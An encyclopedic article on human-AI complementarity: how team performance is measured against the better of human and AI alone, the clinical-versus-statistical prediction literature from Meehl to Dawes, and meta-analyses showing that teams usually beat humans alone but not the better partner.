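# Human-AI complementarity and the performance of human-AI teams

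## What complementarity means and how it is measured

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system working together on a task do better than either does alone. A radiologist who reads a scan with a model's suggestion on the screen is part of a human-AI team, as is a judge who sees a computed risk score before ruling on bail. In most such teams, either the person or the model could answer alone, so whoever runs the team has the simpler option of using just one of them.

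Augmentation is a weaker standard than complementarity. It requires the team to do better than the human alone, but not better than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily the two get confused. It reviewed earlier experiments in which an AI explained its suggestions to people, and found augmentation in nearly all of them and complementarity in almost none. In two of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one, people told fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%. In the other, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

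Bansal and colleagues proposed "complementary performance" as the standard to aim for. Later papers mostly write complementary team performance, and some call it synergy. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, state it as an inequality:

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\ L_{\text{AI}})$$

Here *L* is the loss, which can be any measure of error averaged over the cases, such as the share of wrong answers or the average error in dollars. A lower loss is better. The right-hand side is the loss of the better partner, human or AI. Most teams with a strong AI fail this test, as Hemmer and colleagues note in their review of the experiments.

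### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and someone later checks the answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The human scores 80 and the AI 85. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the partners disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 25 cases. A team that kept every shared answer and chose the correct answer in all 25 disagreements would score 95, the score of perfect selection.

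Real teams settle only some disagreements correctly. If a team settles *k* of the 25 correctly, it scores 70 + *k*, so it needs more than 10 to beat the human and more than 15 to beat the AI. With 12 it scores 82, which is augmentation only, and with 16 it scores 86, which is complementarity. Augmentation is easy to achieve in this example, since a team that tossed a coin at every disagreement would settle 12.5 of them correctly on average and beat the human by 2.5 points.

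In the same example, a person who always follows the AI scores 85. Each correct override adds a point to the team's score, and each wrong one subtracts a point. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general result that, when the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps any answer they agree on, the team outperforms both members exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

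Hemmer and colleagues also count the five cases that both partners get wrong as room for improvement. They call the distance from the better partner's score to a perfect score the complementarity potential, which is 15 points in this example. The team can gain ten of those points by using the human's answer in the right cases. The other five require an answer that neither partner gave, which the team might reach if each partner learns something from the other's reasons. The part of the potential that a team realizes is its complementarity effect, so the team that scored 86 has realized one point out of 15.

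Overturning a shared answer is risky, though. Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which orthopedists looked for spinal fractures with an AI's help. In 26 decisions, the doctor rejected an answer that both had initially given. Ten of these changes corrected a mistake and 16 introduced one. The doctors and AI together still reached 88% accuracy, against 79% for the doctors alone and 78% for the AI alone, because they resolved 83 of their 97 disagreements correctly.

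*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses perfect selection as the baseline, comparing the team with the better answer on each case (95 in the example) instead of the better partner overall (85). A team that only chooses between two answers can match this baseline but not beat it. A team that averages numerical estimates can beat it. If the true price is 100, the person says 90 and the AI says 110, their average is exact, while each of them misses by 10. Ferrario suggests that the stricter baseline may suit high-stakes work. It is useful as a ceiling, but nobody can deploy perfect selection, because that requires knowing in advance who is right. A hospital deciding whether to keep the team, the doctor or the AI needs the ordinary baseline, the better partner overall, and "complementarity" below is measured against that baseline.

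### Where the points go

Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the table, overreliance can cost the team the 10 cases in the top right corner, and underreliance the 15 in the bottom left. (Following the AI in the five cases where both are wrong is overreliance as well, but there the person had no right answer to give up.)

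The final score does not show whether a person relied on the AI too little or too much. One team might keep all 10 of the human's correct answers but accept only two of the AI's 15. Another might accept 12 of the AI's 15 but lose all 10 of the human's. Both teams settle 12 disagreements correctly and score 82, but the person in the first needs to rely on the AI more and the person in the second less.

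The first pattern appears in Campagner and colleagues' knee-scan study, in which radiologists worked with a simulated AI. In 284 decisions the radiologist was wrong and the AI right, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. Radiologists switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 21 of the 223 decisions where they had been right. The team's accuracy was 77%, between the radiologists' 76% and the AI's 80%. Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. These counts fit that explanation poorly, because the radiologists readily overruled the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

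To choose well in a disagreement, the person needs some sign of which cases the AI is likely to get wrong, and the AI's stated confidence can provide one. An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Suppose the AI in the table gives 85% confidence for every answer. It is right in 85 of 100 cases, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the person tell one case from another. Now suppose it gives 95% confidence on 60 cases and gets 57 right, and 70% on the other 40 and gets 28 right. It still gets 85 right and is still perfectly calibrated, but 12 of its 15 errors are now among the 40 less confident answers, so the person knows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

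*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which all the AIs were right 66% of the time but varied in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants with a high-AUC partner were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. An increase of 0.1 in AUC was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in their margin over the better of those two scores.

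Confidence cannot help the team choose the right answer when both partners are wrong, so the team's potential also depends on error correlation, the degree to which the human and the AI err on the same cases. If the errors in the table were independent, the human's 20% error rate and the AI's 15% would produce three shared errors in 100 cases. The table has five, a mild positive correlation. With solo scores of 80 and 85, the number of shared errors could range from zero to 15. Perfect selection between the answers would score 100 if there were no shared errors. If there were 15, the human would be wrong wherever the AI is, so perfect selection would score 85, the same as the AI alone, and choosing between the answers could not produce complementarity.

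This limit shows up in experiments. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that teams beat both partners by only 3–4%, and attributed the small gain to how few cases there were in which exactly one partner was right. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AIs were about as accurate as the participants, and the teams beat both partners on all three tasks. But AI help raised people's scores by 20% on law-school admission questions and by only 2% on book reviews, where human and AI errors overlapped more.

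### Choices that change the verdict

Whether a team meets the inequality depends on whose score is used for "the human". Bansal and colleagues used the average participant. On their beer-review task, unaided people averaged 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%, which is complementarity by the usual definition. But unaided scores had a standard deviation of nine points, so a participant one standard deviation above average scored about 91% alone, higher than the average team. Some of that spread is luck, since each person judged only 50 reviews. An employer who can pick the best reviewer has a higher baseline to beat than one who has to take whoever is available.

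Averages can mislead in a second way. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* that a population can show complementarity even if no single person in it does. Suppose an AI scores 85, and half the people in a group score 75 alone while the other half score 91. The weaker half copy the AI and get 85, and the stronger half ignore it and get 91. The teams then average 88, above both the human average of 83 and the AI's 85, but no team scores higher than its better member would alone. The gain, which may still be worth having, comes entirely from the weaker people using the AI's answers and the stronger people using their own.

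Ruling this out would require each person's score with and without the AI, but many experiments observe people in only one condition. Baek and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the share of people who gain from working with the AI. They credit each person in the unaided group with the better of their own score and the AI's. Then, for any score *t*, they compare the share of that group at or below *t* with the share of the assisted group at or below *t*. If the first share is 70% and the second is 40%, at least 30% of people must have gained from working with the AI, however the individuals in the two groups match up. The largest such difference over all values of *t* gives the best bound. In their experiment on ordering stock, this bound was between 30% and 60% of participants, depending on the task.

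Nearly all of this research measures accuracy, so a team that just equals the AI's accuracy counts as a failure even if it works faster than the person did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people would judge more independently if they saw the AI's answer after giving their own, but acknowledge that this may lose the time saved by using the AI. Because a design can succeed on accuracy and fail on speed, or vice versa, a study that reports only one of them evaluates the design incompletely.

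### A baseline that runs high

The usual comparison is also statistically biased against the team. Researchers estimate accuracy from a finite set of cases, then use the better of two such estimates as the bar for the team. The better estimate is more likely than the other to have benefited from luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking the best treatment in a randomized trial, gives the general result that the larger of two noisy estimates is on average at least as high as the larger of the two true values. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function.

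Suppose the human and the AI each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a study tests each on its own set of 100 cases. Each score then has a standard error of four percentage points, and the higher of the two averages a little over 82%. A team with a true accuracy of 82% is better than both partners, but on average it will score slightly below the higher of their two scores. The team's score is not inflated in the same way because it is a single measurement, whose chance errors average out to zero.

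The bias shrinks with more cases or when one partner is clearly better. In the 100-case example, it would be about 0.4 percentage points if the true rates were 80 and 85. It is most harmful in small studies with evenly matched partners. This is a problem because researchers choose such partners when they want to give complementarity a chance. Researchers can correct for the bias by picking the better partner on one set of cases and scoring it on another. They can also test the team against the human and against the AI separately, and claim complementarity only if the team beats both.

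### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that even when a study avoids all these problems and the team performs best, the result shows less than researchers tend to assume. Complementary team performance is usually defined as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not, and they raise four objections to using this measure as the gold standard for human-AI work.

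Their first objection is that the concept lacks a theory, because saying that humans and AIs have different information and abilities does not explain how their two judgments become one. They also point out that the measure requires the correct answers, so it can be used to evaluate past decisions but not to help a doctor decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. Third, the measure is purely relative, so a human and an AI that both perform badly can pass if they perform less badly together. An average gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. Finally, a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a tiny gain at great expense from a large gain at no expense.

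The objection about relative performance is the most serious of these. A patient wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis, and knowing that the doctor and AI together are more accurate than either alone does not answer that. The other objections are weaker, because measuring accuracy always requires knowing the correct answers, and the size of the gain is easy to report, as Hemmer and colleagues already do.

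As a remedy, Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than as a goal. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Here, the process is the whole routine by which a person consults an AI and reaches a decision. A record of complementarity is one sign that the routine is reliable, alongside others such as sound validation, trained users and monitoring after each update. A routine can be reliable without complementarity, since a person who simply defers to a perfect AI is following a reliable routine but cannot outperform the AI. Complementarity is also not sufficient to show reliability, for the reasons in the third objection. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators against making it a legal requirement.

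For those who do report it, they replace the yes-or-no verdict with two quantities. The gross gain is the better partner's loss minus the team's loss. The net gain subtracts the cost of working together:

$$\text{net gain} = \min(L_{\text{human}},\ L_{\text{AI}}) - L_{\text{team}} - \lambda c$$

where *c* is the cost, in minutes or money, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution will accept. The team that scored 86 avoids one error per 100 cases compared with the AI. If working together adds a minute to each case, that error costs 100 minutes. A hospital that wants at least one avoided error per hour of staff time should let the AI decide alone, while a hospital content with one every three hours should keep the team. Nothing in the accuracy data settles which hospital has the right λ, so Ferrario and colleagues' reporting checklist asks for its value and for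 the method used to set it.

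## Clinical judgment against statistical formulas

Psychologists compared expert judgment with formulas long before modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making forecasts from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them, so the same facts always produce the same forecast. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

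Such a comparison can easily be unfair by accident. In a 1989 article, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set two conditions. The expert and the formula must use the same facts about each case, and the formula must be tested on cases that were not used to set its weights. The weights partly reflect chance patterns in the original cases, so testing the formula on those cases makes it look more accurate than it is. In an example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), a formula predicted students' grades from 10 measures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the grades used to set its weights, but only 0.57 with grades in new cases (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

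Later reviews covered far more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behavior and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6–16%. Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, saying in a 1996 preface that they did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies (quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, using a formula increased accuracy by 13%.

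These averages are modest, and ties were common. But a tie is a poor result for the clinician, because a formula costs almost nothing to run once built.

### Why simple formulas do well

One reason is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, pointed out that boredom, fatigue and illness lead a clinician to judge identical facts differently on different days, and that this random variation can only reduce accuracy. He tried to remove it by replacing each clinician with a model of that clinician. The model weights the facts so as to best reproduce a set of the clinician's past judgments, then uses those weights to make forecasts. Because the weights are fitted to judgments rather than outcomes, the method works even where there are no outcome records.

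Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised the correlation to 0.35, but a model of that average reached 0.33. The averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so the model had little left to remove. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

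Goldberg's equations show what a model of a judge gains and loses:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the correct answers. *Rₑ* measures how well the best linear formula predicts those answers, and *Rₛ* measures how well the linear model of the judge predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* is the correlation between their errors, so a positive *C* means that the judge has some insight a linear formula lacks. For the typical psychologist, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *Rₛ* 0.77, *G* 0.68 and *C* 0.08. With these values, the model's correlation with the correct answers differs from the judge's in two ways: it gains about 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses about 0.05 from discarding the judge's extra insight.

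That extra insight was real but very small. Adding the typical psychologist's ratings to the best linear formula as a twelfth input, with the ideal weight, would have raised the formula's correlation by less than 0.01. A later meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann also found that models of judges succeed, and that correcting for measurement error strengthens the result.

Dawes showed that the source of a linear model's weights matters little, as long as each input counts in the right direction. He called a linear model improper if its weights are not the statistically best ones. Such weights might come from a judge, all be equal, or even be random. The table gives correlations with the true outcome in four of the studies he summarizes.

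| Prediction | Average judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

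Random weights do about as well as the judges' own, which is evidence against the idea that a model of a judge captures special wisdom in how the judge weighs things. They do so because moderate changes to the weights barely change the forecasts. If two inputs are unrelated, doubling the weight of the first gives totals that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the weight of the second instead. Equal weights can even beat fitted ones when data are scarce, because fitted weights pick up too much noise. Dawes says that fitting weights requires 15 or 20 cases per input. Equal weights did better in the grades studies, which had 90 students and 10 inputs, while fitted weights did much better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 inputs.

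People still have to choose the inputs and often measure them, and Dawes thought they were good at both. He cites a study in which doctors recorded relevant evidence but combined it poorly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression model that combined the recorded features did.

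A formula's weights can also come from hundreds of recorded outcomes, while a clinician often never learns what happened to a patient. The outcomes experts do see can mislead them. Dawes gives the example of an admissions officer who feels vindicated when an admitted student succeeds, though the program may have produced much of that success. Similarly, a waiter who expects a poor tip may serve the table badly and get one.

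### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include them, but anyone can see that a professor with one will probably stay home.

The example works because the fact is unmistakable and its effect nearly certain. Most special circumstances that a clinician notices are weaker. Suppose a formula is right in 83% of yes-or-no cases. Overruling it improves accuracy only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A circumstance that lowers its accuracy from 83% to 60% is a good reason for doubt, but the formula's answer is still more likely to be right than the opposite answer.

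Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes to a formula's answers than correct ones. Campagner and colleagues' result implies that a team does worse than its more accurate member in exactly this case. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overruled it less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

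Few early studies let experts see a formula's answer before deciding. *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984) did so with five experienced psychologists and five interns. They looked at the intelligence-test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage, and judged whether each person showed intellectual decline caused by brain damage. Later they judged the same 24 people with a formula's output available. The formula compared each person's IQ with what their education and occupation would suggest, and it was right in 83% of cases. The psychologists' accuracy rose from 58% without the formula to 75% with it, and the interns' rose from 62.5% to 66.5%. The formula therefore augmented both groups' judgments, but neither group achieved complementarity, because both remained less accurate than the formula alone.

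Dawes, Faust and Meehl cite this study as evidence that clinicians do worse than a formula even when they can see its output. The evidence is thin for the experienced psychologists. They scored 75% against the formula's 83%, a difference of two cases that is not statistically significant. Leli and Filskov also counted a group as correct on a case only if at least four of its five members were right, a stricter standard than they applied to the formula. Individually, all five psychologists were less accurate than the formula when working without it. When they could see its output, two matched its 20 correct answers and a third got 21.

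Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave participants a simple rule that was usually right and left them free to ignore it. Participants who learned the correct answer after each case used the rule less and did worse than those who did not. Offering money for good performance had the same effect. In a second experiment, on baseball awards, people who knew a lot about baseball followed the rule less often than people who knew a moderate amount, and were more confident but less accurate.

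Feedback can hurt, even though records of outcomes are one of the formula's advantages, because any rule for an uncertain task will often be wrong and each error tempts people to try something else. Feedback helps when someone tallies it over many cases instead of reacting to the latest one. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stop using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any judge who had done better. Neumann et al. (2021) found that a brief lesson on the evidence led people to use a decision rule more and predict more accurately, but the gain in accuracy did not last.

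### Objections to the comparisons

Critics often said that the studies had used weak clinicians, and one university vice president told Dawes that his research only proved he had used poor judges. But none of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the fitted formula, and only five beat a formula with equal weights. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using financial ratios they had requested. They averaged 74% correct, while a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly. Nine officers beat that ratio, so better judges may exist, but a bank would have to identify them in advance.

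Critics also complained that the tasks were unrepresentative, since researchers favored outcomes that are quick to record, such as first-year grades. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. Clinicians would predict long-range outcomes better than formulas only if the formulas' accuracy fell much faster than theirs, and critics had produced no example in 25 years. This reply is reasonable for time horizons, but it does little to address tasks whose important facts are hard to turn into numbers. Dawes limited his claim to cases where the clinician and the formula use the same codable inputs.

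The most serious objection is that a clinician may learn something from a conversation that no questionnaire records. Dawes, Faust and Meehl required both sides to use the same facts, which made the comparison a fair test of who combines facts better but excluded anything that only the clinician knew. In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer included studies in which clinicians had extra material such as interviews, and still found no advantage for them. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when interviews were part of the evidence.

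Even these results do not show that the clinicians had nothing to add. A clinician may know something that would improve the formula as an extra input, but still judge less accurately than the formula because of poor weighting. Sawyer thought clinicians could contribute most by recording their impressions for a formula to combine. Testing whether a person has useful private information therefore requires a method other than comparing two scores, and researchers have since developed such methods.

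### What carries over to modern AI

People also overrule good advice when it comes from AI. In Campagner and colleagues' knee-scan study, radiologists mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right, much as Dawes, Faust and Meehl would have predicted. The advantage of formulas in consistency carries over less completely to AI. A fixed risk score gives identical patients identical scores, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Averaging several of its answers reduces this variation, as averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments did.

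The old division of labor, in which people choose and code the facts and a formula adds them up, has weakened more. An image model can work directly from a biopsy slide, so it can do what the doctors did well in the Hodgkin's study.

Broken-leg cases are also harder to recognize. Anyone can read the inputs of a five-item formula and see that they don't include a patient's recent bereavement. A model that has processed the whole medical file may already have accounted for the bereavement. If it has, a doctor who adjusts the prediction for it counts the same fact twice.

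## What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. There are more results than experiments because many experiments tried several designs or measures. The analysis included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified.

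The experiments used different units, such as percentage correct or dollars of error. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the scores in the two groups, and *N* is the total number of participants. The term in brackets corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The baseline for complementarity is the human alone or the AI alone, whichever performs better, while for augmentation it is always the human alone.

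The average team did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of nine percentage points, as in Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, the team would score about six points above the human and about two below the better partner. The better-partner baseline is biased upward, which may account for part of this shortfall.

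The AI was the better partner in 249 of the 370 results and the human in 121. Teams scored somewhat higher than the AI alone on average (*g* = 0.30), but the difference was not significant. Using the AI alone for every task would therefore have had no clear advantage over using teams throughout. An organization would have had to know which partner was better at each task to do better than the teams.

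### How much the results vary

The average is a weak predictor of how any particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the complementarity results reflects real differences between experiments and conditions, and the rest reflects chance in who took part. They estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread around the average of −0.23, about 42% of them are positive. The raw share is similar, with the team beating both partners in 140 (44%) of the 315 results on the accuracy of decisions.

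The table shows how the average differs between groups of results, with 95% confidence intervals for complementarity.

| Results | Number | Team against better partner | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
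| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Decisions: yes or no | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.56 |
| Decisions: several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | 0.70 |
| Decisions: a number | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) | 0.91 |

Teams did much better compared with the baseline when the human was better at the task than the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

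Much of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that a better AI sets a higher baseline for the team to beat. Suppose an AI's advice raises a person's score from 80 to 84. If the AI scores 76 alone, the team has achieved complementarity, but if the AI scores 90 alone, the team falls six points short of it. A person who ignored the AI would lose nothing in the first case and 10 points in the second. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because people gained more from AIs that were better than them (0.74) than from AIs that were worse (0.40), but the larger gain was not enough to reach the higher baseline.

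This arithmetic explains the losses better than the gains, because a person can gain from a weaker AI only by accepting its advice selectively. A much weaker AI may also have little to offer. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts who used AI advice and concluded that teams outperform both the expert alone and the AI alone when the two perform at similarly high levels.

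### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which people distinguished fake hotel reviews from genuine ones and identified birds in photographs.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
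| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was a mock-up whose accuracy the researchers had fixed. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. In the hotel task, the difficult items were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

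Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who worked with the AI that it was 90% accurate, when its true accuracy was 73%. Half of these participants also saw a warning beside each difficult item, for example that the AI was right on only 20% of items of that type. The team scores in the table come from the participants who saw the warnings.

The bird results do not fit Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation well. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI. People could usually tell the two species apart, but this skill did not stop them from following the AI when it was wrong. Participants who saw the warnings avoided this loss and still benefited from the AI's help with the ordinary birds. They were able to answer without the AI, and the researchers had told them when to distrust it.

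In the hotel task, the warnings made no significant difference on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants did not know what to do when the AI was probably wrong. But the question was yes-or-no, so a participant could have scored 26 out of 30 (87%) without reading any reviews, by following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing its answer whenever a warning appeared. Participants therefore failed to use information that would have let them beat the AI and achieve complementarity, even if they were bad at spotting fake reviews.

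A third task in the study, on satellite images, also doesn't fit the explanation well. People working alone scored about 90%, beating the AI by more than in the bird task, yet neither the AI's answers nor the warnings raised their overall score significantly, although they had less room to improve. None of these comparisons is strong evidence, since each group had about 25 people and the bird team's gain over unaided people was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

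### Decisions and creation

The 2024 analysis also separates decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number, from creation tasks, in which they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. Teams performed worse than the better partner alone on decision tasks and slightly better on creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

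Another possibility is that the AIs of the time were poor at creative work, so the human was more often the better partner. Teams outperformed the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks but only 0.22 on decision tasks, which suggests this. The AI's relative weakness could also explain differences among decision tasks. Losses were large on yes-or-no questions and numerical estimates but absent when people chose among several categories, where teams also outperformed the AI alone by the widest margin. The analysis has only 34 creation results, too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the AI's relative weakness.

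Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that teams would do better on decisions if the AI handled only the parts it does best, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. The four results from these experiments averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

### Newer AI systems

Few of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used anything like a current language model. Some used simple statistical models, and 65 results came from simulated AIs like the one in the bird study. The average complementarity effect rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Teams also did better with deep neural networks (−0.02) than with simpler models (−0.59). It was therefore still possible that complementarity would become normal once people worked with more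 capable systems.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later tested this with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, by pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat the human alone, with a *g* of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and again fell short of the better partner, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still significant. These results show that generative AI has not made complementarity the usual outcome in experiments. They do not show that teams have become worse, because the intervals for the old and new estimates overlap.

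The estimate for complementarity is based on much less evidence than the one for augmentation. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 results. Most experiments with generative AI therefore cannot show whether the human added anything to what the AI would have done unaided. The 54 experiments that measured the AI alone may also differ from the rest in their tasks or participants.

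AI agents did most of the work in the new analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and they rerun the process as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check others. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose data it reviewed. These checks support the accuracy of the extracted numbers, but the samples are too small to rule out occasional errors.

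The age of the evidence is a more important limitation. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after the experiments. Many of the AIs that participants used were probably much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

As in the 2024 analysis, people gained more from AIs that outperformed them, and on creation tasks people and AIs performed about equally well alone. Teams that divided the work also came closer to complementarity or exceeded it more often (*p* = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they examined many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

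### Explanations and feedback

Many researchers have tried to help people judge an AI's advice by adding explanations, which might highlight the words that most affected the AI's answer or show a similar case from its training data. In the 2024 analysis, such explanations made almost no difference to complementarity, which averaged −0.25 with them and −0.21 without.

That comparison is across experiments, which may have used different tasks and AIs. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled direct comparisons from 27 articles in which separate groups of people did the same classification task with different kinds of help. People who saw the AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help, with a *g* of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit came from the answer itself, since they did only slightly better than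 people who saw the answer without an explanation, with a *g* of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

Even the small additional benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Haag did not compare teams with the AI working alone, so these results measure augmentation and cannot establish whether any team achieved complementarity.

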